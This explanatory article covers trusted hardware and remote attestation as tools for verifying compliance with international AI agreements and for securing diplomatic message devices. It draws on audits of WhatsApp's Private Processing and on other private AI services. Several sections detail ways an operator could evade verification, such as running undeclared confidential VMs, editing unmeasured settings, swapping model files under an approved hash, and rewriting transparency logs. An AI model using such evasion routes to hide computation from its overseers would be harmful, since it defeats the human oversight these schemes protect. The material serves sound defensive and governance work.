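# Trusted hardware and secure endpoints for verifying AI systems and diplomatic messages

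## What trusted hardware is asked to prove

Trusted hardware is computing equipment, usually a processor, whose circuits can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a statement identifying that program. It lets people rely on a computer they don't own. Chip makers developed the current generation for cloud computing, where a hospital or bank may want to rent servers without letting the cloud company read its files. Researchers on AI governance have since proposed using the same technology for the harder job of letting rival states check each other's compliance with rules on large AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features built into AI chips as one of six ways to do this.

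The underlying problem is older than that proposal. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, calls it secure remote computation, which means running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some guarantee that the data stay secret and the computation stays intact. Mathematical methods alone solve only part of the problem, and they are slow. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but Costan and Devadas judged it impractically slow and suited only to a limited family of computations. It also doesn't show that the machine performed the right operations, as the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) points out. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a particular AI model produced a particular output without revealing the model, but they slow the model down by several orders of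 magnitude, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). Hardware is much faster, but everyone has to trust whoever made the chip.

Some evidence has to come from the machine itself, in a form that its owner could not have made up. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk he gave as director of the industry consortium, Bursell imagines asking a man named Phil to run a program in a protected part of his computer. Bursell would ask for this protection only because he doesn't trust Phil, so Phil's assurance that he has done it is worthless.

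In a hypothetical case, a company in one state operates 10,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) used to train and run large models. Its government has agreed with a rival state that the site may run approved models with certain safeguards switched on, but may not train new ones. An inspector from the rival state has to check that the site complies. She will learn little by walking round the building, because a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The company refuses to show her its customers' conversations or its model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model and account for much of its commercial value. It also owns the machines, writes the software, employs the technicians and keeps the records. The company is called the operator, meaning whoever physically runs the machines,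 and the inspector is called the verifier, meaning whoever examines the evidence and decides whether to rely on it.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

The evidence rests on a few cryptographic tools, all of them in daily use on the web.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing even one bit gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share a hash. An inspector who holds the hash of an approved model can therefore recognise that model later without owning a copy. A hash can also fix a record in advance. Gloria Z describes a log in which a company declares that a certain server produced output Y from input X with model M at a certain time, giving hashes in place of the raw data. The conversation stays hidden, but the company cannot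 later substitute a more innocent one because its hash would not match.

Encryption hides content. Symmetric encryption uses a single secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast enough to apply to everything that passes between a processor and its memory, but both parties need the key beforehand, which is hard to arrange between strangers. Public-key encryption uses two mathematically linked keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Because this is slow, two machines normally use public-key methods only to agree on a new symmetric key, then encrypt most of their data with that key.

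A digital signature also needs a key pair. The owner combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show who that was or whether the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device. Certificates can form a chain. In the chain that *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes for AMD's server processors, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, the intermediate key certifies an individual chip's key, and the chip's key signs the evidence. A verifier who has only AMD's public root key can therefore trace evidence to a single remote processor. No higher key certifies the root key. It is a root of trust, a component or key that everyone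 must assume is correct because nothing more fundamental can check it. Gloria Z notes that anyone who controlled AMD's root key could certify keys for chips that do not exist and sign whatever evidence they liked.

### Four features of a protected processor

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones that behave like separate computers. The hypervisor, and anyone who controls it, can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that neither the hypervisor nor the machine's operator should be able to read or change what runs there. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. It counts system administrators and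 the infrastructure's owner among the possible outsiders.

Isolation comes from access rules in the circuitry. AMD's SEV-SNP, a set of features in its server processors, maintains a table with one entry for every four-kilobyte page of memory that a virtual machine might use. Each entry records the page's owner, and the processor blocks writes from anyone else. The principle, according to AMD (2020), is that a virtual machine that reads its own private memory must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. With encryption alone, a hostile administrator who could not read a page could still save its encrypted contents and restore them later, making a password that had been cancelled in the meantime valid again.

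Memory encryption covers data outside the processor package. Inside the chip, the data are unencrypted because the circuits have to calculate with them. Before sending data to the separate memory chips, the processor encrypts them with a key that software cannot read. AMD's and Intel's designs give each protected virtual machine its own key.

The third feature is measurement. The hardware records a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of the software or settings that the machine has loaded. In Intel's SGX, the processor hashes a program's contents as the untrusted operating system loads them, and finalizes the hash before the program starts. Even an operator who controls the loading therefore cannot misreport what he loaded.

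Finally, each chip holds a unique secret that supports its signing key. In attestation, the chip signs its measurements and a remote party checks them. The signed statement is called the attestation report.

None of the four is much use alone. Without the secret key, anyone could submit a plausible fake measurement, and without isolation, the operator could have a legitimate program measured and then overwrite it.

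Even with all four in place, attestation does not stop the operator from running something else. Costan and Devadas state that the computer's owner can load any software into a protected container. Users protect themselves by refusing to send their data when they see an unexpected hash. A hospital can do this, but the inspector cannot, because she brings no data that the company needs. A wrong hash or missing report helps her only if the agreement requires the company to produce a correct hash for each chip and treats a missing report as a breach.

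### One process or a whole virtual machine

Commercial designs differ in how much they put inside the boundary. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects only part of an application. That part, called an enclave, holds the secret data and the code that works on it. In Costan and Devadas's example, a cloud service processes confidential medical images. The code that decrypts an image, processes it and encrypts the result goes inside the enclave. The code that receives and stores the uploads stays outside, since it handles only encrypted images. This keeps down the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the assurance to hold. But it makes more work for programmers. According to Gloria Z, early TEEs such as SGX had tight memory limits and required purpose-built software.

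A confidential virtual machine puts a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, inside the boundary. Intel offers this as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD as SEV-SNP. Existing programs run with little or no rewriting, which makes the approach far more practical for AI. But the trusted computing base is larger, so a flaw in the virtual machine's own operating system now weakens the assurance. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) includes the processor, several software modules signed by Intel, and the tenant's entire software stack in TDX's trusted computing base. Some of those Intel modules are SGX enclaves that take part in attestation, so a serious break in SGX can also damage confidence in TDX reports.

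Accelerators need their own protection because a GPU has processing cores and memory that the main processor does not manage. For the site with 10,000 accelerators, the inspector would want evidence from both kinds of chip.

### What a verifier may want to establish

An attestation report can pass every check and still leave most of the inspector's questions unanswered, because "verified" may refer to four different claims.

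One thing trusted hardware is used to prove is that data stay private. This matters indirectly to the inspector, because the company will cooperate only if its weights and its customers' conversations stay hidden from her. The protection ends at the edge of the TEE. Gloria Z describes a user who runs a personal AI agent in a TEE on Amazon's servers and confirms by attestation that the right software is running. The language model behind the agent belongs to another company and runs elsewhere, so the agent sends the user's prompts out of the protected area. The user's data are therefore not private from the company that supplies the model, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

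Another claim to be proved is that the hardware is running the declared software. Privacy depends on this because altered software could send the data anywhere. The proof also assures the inspector that the approved model produced the outputs the company attributes to it. Even if the company names the right model, it might exaggerate the size of a real job, declaring 1,000 accelerators for work that needs 900 and using the other 100 for something else.

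A hash cannot show whether the software follows the agreed rules. Gloria Z gives the hypothetical example of a photo-storage service that runs in a confidential virtual machine and proves to its users that its code is unaltered. The users did not write that code, so it could guarantee their privacy or guarantee that the service keeps their data for ever. Somebody has to read the source code or test the program to find out. Similarly, the inspector has to establish whether every request passes through the agreed safeguards before it reaches the model, and whether the program offers any way round them.

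The remaining claim is completeness, meaning that the company's declarations leave out no relevant computation. Baker and colleagues split this into two tasks: ruling out undeclared work on known clusters of chips, and ruling out undeclared clusters. A TEE does not accomplish even the first task. Its report describes one protected environment, and the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine alongside it, with a different model and no monitoring. Neither can access the other's contents, because the design is meant to isolate them. Gloria Z estimates how much computation a small undeclared share of a site could perform. If each of 10,000 accelerators performs 10^15 operations per second, 1 per cent of the site performs 10^17 per second. In about 100 days that adds up to roughly 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research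 Institute, an American AI safety organisation.

Baker and colleagues combine the claims by reasoning that if every declared use complies with the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then all uses comply. They warn that a party that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, excellent evidence about declared software adds little if a party can hide a tenth of its chips.

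Commercial buyers paid for the development of TEEs, and they mostly wanted their data kept private and the declared software run. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine usually chooses the software itself and can judge whether it is suitable. Such buyers did not ask for completeness because they had no reason to care what else the data centre computed.

### Four adversaries

Engineers judge a security system against a stated adversary, and protection that holds against a burglar may fail against the locksmith.

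The weakest of the four is an outside intruder, who breaks in over the network or rents space on the same physical machine to spy on other customers. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, lists such a tenant among the adversaries of cloud confidential computing, along with a malicious insider on the customer's side. TEEs defend well against the tenant. They protect less against the insider, or against a hacker who gets in through a bug in the protected program, because the design treats the contents of the virtual machine as trusted.

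A cloud operator is a stronger adversary because it controls the machine. According to Powell, a hostile operator might run a malicious hypervisor, install devices that read memory directly, misconfigure the platform, or tamper with the customer's software before starting it. Commercial TEEs are meant to protect against this adversary, although AMD took several years to design for it. Its 2016 and 2017 designs assumed a hypervisor that was not malicious but might contain exploitable bugs. SEV-SNP assumes that the hypervisor is malicious and may attack together with other components.

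In the commercial model, a customer distrusts the host. This model fits poorly when a company may be hiding its own conduct, because the customer, the host and the author of the software are then the same firm, and the party that distrusts it is a third party. The evidence can still be useful. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could request and check the same attestation reports as an ordinary user of the service. But the company has physical access to the hardware, and no independent cloud firm controls that access.

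The strongest adversary is a state that holds the machines, has laboratories and intelligence services, and has leverage over the chip maker. It may be able to compel the manufacturer to surrender signing keys or weaken a design. The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated aim is to make an attack no longer "economically or logically viable". It concedes that nation states may weigh those considerations differently, and it does not claim to stop such an adversary. It also excludes from its scope attacks during chip manufacture and at the point where keys are generated or installed. According to Cheng and colleagues, Intel publishes source code for several of the modules it signs, but TDX users must also trust that the signed version matches the code they reviewed.

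Much of the argument over these limits concerns physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts "basic" physical attacks as in scope, including eavesdropping on the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory chips. The vendors promise less. AMD covers the removal of memory chips for later analysis but not attacks on the bus while the virtual machine is running. For software attacks, Intel (2026) claims to protect secrecy and integrity and to protect against the replay of old data. For physical attacks, it claims partial protection of secrecy, at best partial protection of integrity, and no protection against replay.

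In 2025 researchers defeated AMD's and Intel's protections by attaching devices to the memory hardware. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would not release a mitigation, because the attack was outside its published threat model. Intel likewise kept its "out of scope" position in *TEE.fail* (2025). The security technologist Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) on his blog, Schneier on Security, that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

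Which side is right depends on who owns the building. A customer of a large cloud company can reasonably count on that company's locks and cameras to keep strangers away from the memory bus. Intel (2025) sensibly advises anyone relying on a platform to understand its physical protection, but this is hard to do from a distance. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) observes that attestations do not identify the operator who hosts a confidential virtual machine. The inspector knows who the operator is, but her position is worse than the cloud customer's because the 10,000 accelerators are protected by the guards of the very company she is inspecting.

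Set against the four claims, the vendors' published threat models come out roughly as follows.

| Claim | Outside intruder | Cloud operator | Company hiding its own conduct | State with leverage over the chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data stay private | Yes | Yes, against software attacks | Partly | No |
| The declared software runs | Yes | Yes, against software attacks | Partly | No |
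| The software follows the agreed rules | Only with a review of the code | Only with a review of the code | Only with a review of the code | No |
| Nothing was left undeclared | No | No | No | No |

The protection is partial because it lasts only as long as the company limits itself to software attacks, and a company with physical access to the hardware and a reason to tamper with it may not. Published designs can also fall short in practice. Baker and colleagues expect the relevant security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be less than robust, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system. Some researchers would rather design for the strongest adversary from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardware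 serving several states would need fully open, auditable designs and enclosures that withstand tampering by a state.

### The same question in a message device

Governments that exchange sensitive messages face the inspector's problem on a much smaller machine. Good encryption protects a message as it travels between two capitals, but not at the endpoints, the devices at either end of the encrypted channel. The message has to be readable there so that one person can write it and another can read it. If a device copies the text before encrypting it, a stronger cipher does not help.

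Suppose two hostile governments each keep a dedicated device for their leaders to exchange messages in a crisis, as in the proposed CATALINK system. Each government wants to be sure that only the intended reader sees a message and that both devices run the agreed program unaltered. The program must also work as it should, for instance by displaying every message exactly as the sender wrote it. Completeness here means that the device contains no undisclosed parts, such as a microphone, a radio or a second processor.

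The inspector and the government distrust different people, though. The inspector distrusts the company because it holds the machines. A government guards its own message device but distrusts whoever designed and built it, especially if the other side helped. It must also rely on a matching device in a foreign capital that it cannot open whenever it likes. But sending text takes very little computing power, so the designers can choose slow, simple components that both sides can examine. Anyone who needs 10,000 of the fastest chips available doesn't have that option.

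AMD and the Confidential Computing Consortium both decline to promise that a protected program will run at all, because whoever controls the machine can always switch it off. This limit is a bigger problem for leaders communicating in a crisis than for a commercial customer. A hospital can change cloud companies if its provider switches off the program, but two leaders may have no other channel. A leader whose screen goes blank has to guess whether the device has failed or the other side has decided not to answer.

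## Recording exactly what software runs

A server loads its software in stages. When it powers on, the processor runs a small program built into the chip, which loads the firmware that sets up memory and other devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the applications. Each program controls the whole machine when it picks the next one, so a tampered bootloader can load a tampered kernel that hides every later trace of the tampering. The inspector therefore needs a record of the entire sequence that no later program can revise.

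### Measured boot

Measured boot produces such a record. Each program hashes the next one before handing over control, and sends the hash to a register, a small store inside the hardware. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only extend the register by this rule:

`new register = H(old register || H(component))`

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on. Each new value is computed from the old one, so the final value depends on every component and on their order. A malicious program can add hashes after it starts, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the previous program recorded.

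Measured boot lets every component run, and whoever reads the register afterwards decides whether to rely on the machine. A related technique, secure boot, instead blocks any component that lacks a valid signature.

A toy hash function that keeps only the remainder after dividing a number by 97 illustrates the rule. Suppose the approved firmware, kernel and application have the hashes 31, 58 and 07. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 31 gives 0031, which leaves a remainder of 31, and this becomes the register's new value. Joining 31 and 58 gives 3158, which leaves 54. Joining 54 and 07 gives 5407, which leaves 72. An inspector who has the three approved hashes can do the same calculation and will expect the register to hold 72.

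If the company installs an altered kernel with the hash 59, the register ends at 75 instead of 72, and the inspector sees the mismatch. If the company instead edits a settings file that switches the application's safeguards on or off, the register still ends at 72, because no program hashed that file.

| Stage | Approved software | Altered kernel | Altered settings file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 | 00 |
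| After the firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| After the kernel | 54 | 55 | 54 |
| After the application | 72 | 75 | 72 |

Measuring the settings file as a fourth component solves the problem. If the file's hash is 20, the register ends at 42, while an edited file with the hash 21 would make it end at 43. Because there are only 97 possible values in this example, the company could quickly find an altered kernel that also produced the approved result. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2^256 possible values, far too many to search.

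Real systems often combine measurement with a simpler method, in which a measured program carries the expected hash of the next file and stops if the file doesn't match. WhatsApp's Private Processing, a service that lets an AI model summarise users' encrypted messages on Meta's servers, works this way. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), AMD's processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up settings and a small starter file system. The starter file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. Software in the main file system then checks the application and the model.

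### From a hash to readable code

The inspector cannot recover a file from its hash, so she has to obtain the files, calculate the value they should give and compare it with the value in the report. Even when the two match, all she has is compiled machine code, which is slow and difficult to review. The company can also give her readable source code, but it may not be the code the company compiled.

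A reproducible build closes this gap by compiling source code so that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical program. Gloria Z explains that the developer has to fix every input, including the compiler, the system libraries and the build scripts, by exact version and hash. The inspector's engineers can then compile the code on their own machines and compare hashes. Most software isn't built this way. Compilers often write the date or a folder name into the program, for example, which changes its hash.

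When a build cannot be reproduced, an outside builder such as GitHub Actions can compile the code and sign a statement that a particular version of the source produced a program with a particular hash. The inspector then has to trust the builder, and a rival state may not want to trust one run by an American company such as GitHub.

The security firm Trail of Bits found neither safeguard in place when it audited Private Processing before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta was compiling its bootloader by hand and fetching it from internal storage. One developer could replace it with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of the hashes it checks, instead of all 32. The same developer could then make a malicious starter file system whose hash matches in those 4 bytes, which takes about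 four billion tries and is easy for a computer. The measurement would be genuine, and it would match a release that Meta had approved and published. The auditors thought it highly unlikely that anyone would notice, including Meta's own security engineers.

Meta has since automated its builds, and every program in the system now comes from recorded source code or matches a recorded hash. This helps Meta control its own staff, but the complete images were still not reproducible when the auditors returned in May 2025. Outsiders therefore could not get full assurance by reading source code.

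### Transparency logs

A company that publishes its source code could still run a second, secret version on a few machines. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect deletion or alteration. The company logs the measurement of each release, and its users' phones send data only to machines whose measurements appear in the log. The company could still release malicious software, but doing so would leave a permanent entry that researchers could find.

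Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency", and it suits a phone company better than an arms inspector. If a researcher exposes a bad release after three months, the company suffers a scandal. In the same three months, the site with 10,000 accelerators could do a great deal of forbidden work, since at full speed it would reach the proposed treaty's strict threshold of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. The inspector would therefore want to review each release before it runs.

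Many logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The keeper of the log hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left. The keeper signs the root. To prove that the log contains an entry, the keeper supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The verifier combines these with the entry's own hash and checks that the result matches the signed root. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a log with a million entries has about 20 levels, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes about 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the hashes of all the entries.

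This works only if everyone sees the same root. A dishonest keeper could maintain one tree for the inspector and another for everyone else. In its rules for website certificate logs, Apple forbids presenting conflicting views of the tree at different times or to different parties. Readers can catch a keeper who breaks such a rule by comparing the signed roots they received.

Cloudflare, an American internet company, keeps WhatsApp's log as a simple series of numbered, signed entries rather than as a tree. Hess and colleagues point out that no hash ties an entry to the one before it, so Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite the log's history. Two researchers would have to compare every entry to notice. Hess and colleagues recommend hashing each new entry together with the previous digest, essentially as measured boot does. Two people who agreed on the latest digest would then agree on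 the entire history. Meta replied that the attack would need two separate companies to conspire, and in October 2026 it still described the log as a simple one. The auditors gave the problem their lowest rating because such a conspiracy was outside their remit. An inspector from a rival state could hardly rule out such a conspiracy, since both companies answer to the same government.

### What four private AI services publish

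Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil run AI services meant to keep the operator from reading users' requests. They differ in how much they let outsiders inspect.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute service handles iPhone requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple promised in *Private Cloud Compute*, its 2024 description of the design, to log the measurements of all code on its servers and to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it. Anyone with a suitable Mac can download a release, check the log for consistency and run the server software in a virtual machine, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple has also released the source code of some key components under a restrictive licence, but most of what researchers receive is compiled code. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested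 code.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries there too. Apple also counts the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base and subjects it to the same transparency, whereas most designs treat the host as hostile. Google Cloud describes the host software, which the two companies developed together, as open source.

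WhatsApp is less open. Meta logs the hashes of its programs, models and prompts, but it gives the programs only to "eligible researchers" and keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) private. Outside reviewers can examine the private files only under a non-disclosure agreement. Ordinary users can export a record of their own requests, including the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature.

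Google and Tinfoil each run their own private AI service in production, and both have published descriptions of their designs. The open-source host software is part of the service that Google runs for Apple, so it is not evidence about Google's own service.

The main shortcoming of the Apple and WhatsApp arrangements for the inspector is that they were designed to answer privacy questions. Outsiders can study mostly the code around the model, because WhatsApp keeps its models private and Apple's research tools come with demonstration models. A researcher can learn a lot about where a user's message goes but much less about what the model would do with it.

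### What the WhatsApp audit found

Trail of Bits carried out its audit in February 2025. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it, with full access to the source code and to working machines. They assumed the attacker was a Meta insider who could reach the servers. They did not attempt physical attacks or review the firmware from AMD and NVIDIA or Cloudflare's software. Meta also commissioned a separate assessment, published as NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

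Hess and colleagues reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Two of those eight were real cases of the settings-file problem in the toy example.

One vulnerability involved environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Each confidential virtual machine received a disk of configuration files from its host, and nothing measured that disk. One of the files set environment variables, and Linux has a variable that makes a program load extra code before its own. An insider could have put malicious code on the disk and used that variable to run it with full privileges.

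The other concerned ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied a table describing a fake device that could read or change protected memory. The auditors tried this and wrote a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory.

In either attack, a user's phone would have received a genuine report with the approved measurement and then sent its messages to a compromised machine. Neither attack would have required breaking the encryption, the hash function or AMD's chip.

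Meta added a bootloader that checks the ACPI tables against an expected hash, and the processor's measurement includes that hash. Meta also restricted the configuration disk, which can now set only a fixed list of variables, with short values made up of harmless characters. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), developers must either measure each piece of data or treat it as potentially hostile.

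Measuring a file is also useless if the system ignores a mismatch. When the auditors altered a file that should have matched the log, the checking program reported an error and the main service started anyway. Phones would also accept proofs from any of the logs that Cloudflare kept for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored. Meta fixed both faults.

By the end of the follow-up reviews, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight unresolved, which the auditors had all rated low or informational. In some cases Meta argued that its own code reviews and access controls made an attack unlikely. This is a fair answer to concerns about a rogue employee, but the inspector is concerned about the company itself, which controls the reviews.

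### After the machine has started

A measurement describes a file as it was when it loaded. Gloria Z points out that a program can be present and never run, and that an attacker who takes over the kernel later can swap libraries or alter settings without affecting the launch measurement. A request that exploits a bug can also change what a program does in memory without changing any file, so the next attestation report will contain the same hash as the last one.

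Designers try to make the running system hard to change. Apple's servers run only code on a signed list that nobody can change while the machine is running, and they have no remote login. Meta loads each application once, at start-up, and must reset the virtual machine to load a different version. According to Gloria Z, the launch measurement in Tinfoil's design covers a configuration file and a small program that runs before anything else. That program enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from attached devices such as GPUs, and adds the results to the signed report.

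These arrangements depend on software inside the virtual machine. When Meta was planning to put its applications in separate containers, Hess and colleagues warned the company that an application that broke out of its container might produce reports with false measurements of the containers. The processor's launch measurement would still be correct, but it would cover only the base system. Meta's regular restarts remove tampering that exists only in memory, but they do not stop an attacker from tampering again.

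Unchanged software can also become unsafe when someone discovers a flaw in it. Phones running WhatsApp originally accepted any version Meta had ever logged, so an insider could have brought back an old release with a known flaw. After the audit, Meta made logged virtual machine images expire after three weeks. It also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours.

### Hashing a model

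A hash identifies a model reliably only if it covers everything that affects how the machine reads the weights, and it is easy to leave something out.

In Private Processing, for example, Meta hashed a folder of private files by taking the files in alphabetical order, hashing the contents of each one and then hashing the results together, leaving out the file names. Hess and colleagues imagine a folder with one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Someone could move the long prompt into a new file called "ignored" and put the short prompt in the file for long conversations. The contents would still be in the same order, so the folder would have the same hash, but the service would use the wrong prompt. With weights, someone could include a second model in a file that the software appeared to ignore, get the folder approved and then rename the files. The auditors recommended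 packing the folder into a single archive that preserves the names, and hashing that. Their summary lists the issue as resolved, but their detailed results list it as unresolved.

The arrangement of the weights also matters. A company that wants to hide its model's architecture might hash the weights as one long list, which leaves out how they are arranged. The list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 can fill a grid of two rows and three columns or one of three rows and two columns, and the two grids give different results in a calculation. According to Gloria Z, a badly specified scheme could allow two models with significantly different properties to share a hash, even if the hash function is sound.

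She sees a similar danger in taking the hash too early. Companies often compress weights before use by storing each number with fewer digits, which is called quantization. If the company hashes the weights before compressing them, the hash does not cover the numbers that the accelerators use. The compression program might round a weight of 0.37 to 0.4 or 0.3, or replace it with something unrelated. The inspector should ask for a hash of the compressed weights. Alternatively, she could have the compression program and its settings measured along with the original weights, provided that the program always gives the same output for the same input.

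A file of weights may contain code. Private Processing originally stored its models in a Python format called pickle, which can run commands when a program opens the file. Meta has since switched to a format designed to hold only weights.

### What to measure in an AI service

Even a hash of the weights is not enough to establish how a service behaves, because the same model will respond differently with a different system prompt or without its safety filter. Meta's log now has 12 categories, including prompts, a list of trending topics and the thresholds for integrity checks. At the inspector's site, the measurements would have to cover at least the following.

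| What to measure | What the company could do if it were left out |
|---|---|
| Processor firmware versions and the virtual machine's security settings | Use firmware with known flaws, or leave debugging access open |
| The virtual machine's firmware, bootloader and hardware tables | Add a fake device that reads or changes protected memory |
| The kernel, its start-up settings and the starter file system | Disable the checks on everything that loads later |
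| The main file system and all software libraries | Replace a library that the model software depends on |
| The model software, safety filters and logging code | Let requests bypass the filters or leave them out of the log |
| Settings files, environment variables and launch options | Load extra code or switch off a safeguard |
| The weights as the accelerators use them, with file names, order, grid sizes and number format | Run a different model under an approved hash |
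| System prompts and filter thresholds | Change how the approved model behaves |
| GPU firmware and security mode | Send data to an unprotected or fake accelerator |
| Anything that loads after start-up | Introduce unapproved software once the checks are over |

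## Checking an attestation and tying it to an encrypted channel

To use the approved measurements, the inspector must compare them with the actual measurements from a machine she doesn't control, sent over a network the company runs. If she then sends that machine a secret, she also needs to know that no other machine receives it. In 2026, researchers showed that in several products an attacker could collect a genuine attestation report from one machine and receive the secret on another.

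### One exchange, message by message

In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe the exchange in Cocos AI, their platform that lets parties compute on shared data without revealing it. To contact a program inside a confidential virtual machine, the user's program, called the client, first sends a nonce, a random number that it will never use again, here 64 bytes long. Without a nonce, a company could save a good attestation report and replay it months later.

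The program inside the TEE makes a new key pair for this one connection. It joins the public key to the nonce, hashes the two together and passes the hash to the processor, which copies it into a field called report data:

`report data = H(public key || nonce)`

The processor signs this field together with the measurements, so the report contains one value chosen by the software alongside measurements it could not choose. The program puts the report and the public key in a certificate and sends the certificate to the client.

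The client verifies the report's signature and the chain of certificates leading to AMD's or Intel's root key. If all the signatures are valid, a genuine chip signed the report. The client then hashes the public key it received together with the nonce it sent, and compares the result with the report data. A match shows that the report is new and that the software inside the TEE supplied this key. Last, the client compares the other fields with a policy file, which lists the expected measurements, the oldest acceptable firmware and the permitted security settings. It sends its secrets only if every check succeeds.

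On AMD's chips, the firmware check is hard to cheat. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, note that these chips derive their signing key from both a secret in the chip and the firmware version. A chip rolled back to old firmware with a known flaw cannot sign as though it had the new version.

The nonce makes the signature fresh, but the measurement still dates from when the software loaded. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, pointed out in March 2026 that the evidence would be completely fresh only if the TEE measured its software again.

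### Who checks the evidence

In the IETF's remote attestation architecture (RATS), the attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the signed report. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the approved measurements, and with endorsements, such as AMD's root certificates, then issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to decide whether to rely on the machine. In Cocos AI the client is both verifier and relying party, and so is the inspector if her own engineers check the reports.

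When the verifier and the relying party belong to different organisations, the evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which sends it to the verifier to check. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to any relying party that asks for it.

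Most customers would rather not check attestations themselves. According to one of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to be able to. Intel and NVIDIA both run services that check attestations. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security firm CENSUS used the two together to evaluate a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU on Google's cloud.

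A customer who accepts a pass has to trust the service's software, its signing key and its judgment of which firmware is safe. For a bank that rents an Intel machine, a pass from Intel adds little risk, since the bank already depends on Intel's chip and root key. The risk is greater for the inspector, because a government that wanted to deceive her could pressure the checking service to approve one bad machine, and she would have no evidence to examine afterwards. If she does the checking herself, she still depends on the chip maker's root key, but she can run her own checking program, keep every report and recheck old ones when someone discovers a flaw.

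### Releasing a key after the check

Attestation is more effective when the machine needs something that only the relying party can provide. For example, a hospital can store encrypted records on a cloud company's disks and keep the decryption key in a key service that the hospital controls. When the hospital's confidential virtual machine starts, it sends the key service an attestation report. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the public key tied to that report, and sends it back. If the machine's software has been altered, the check fails and the machine can't decrypt the records.

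Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the key encrypting a protected machine's memory disappears when the machine shuts down. Anything meant to survive a restart or move between machines therefore needs a longer-lived key. Ordinary cloud software relies on a control program run by the operator when giving out such keys. Attestation lets the key service rely on the chip instead.

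The inspector holds no such key. The two states could agree to keep the approved model encrypted and let her release the key only to machines that pass attestation. But a company that trained the model has had the unencrypted weights and could have kept a copy. Controlling the key would restrain the company only for something it had never held unencrypted, such as a model that another firm delivered in encrypted form.

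### Relay and diversion attacks

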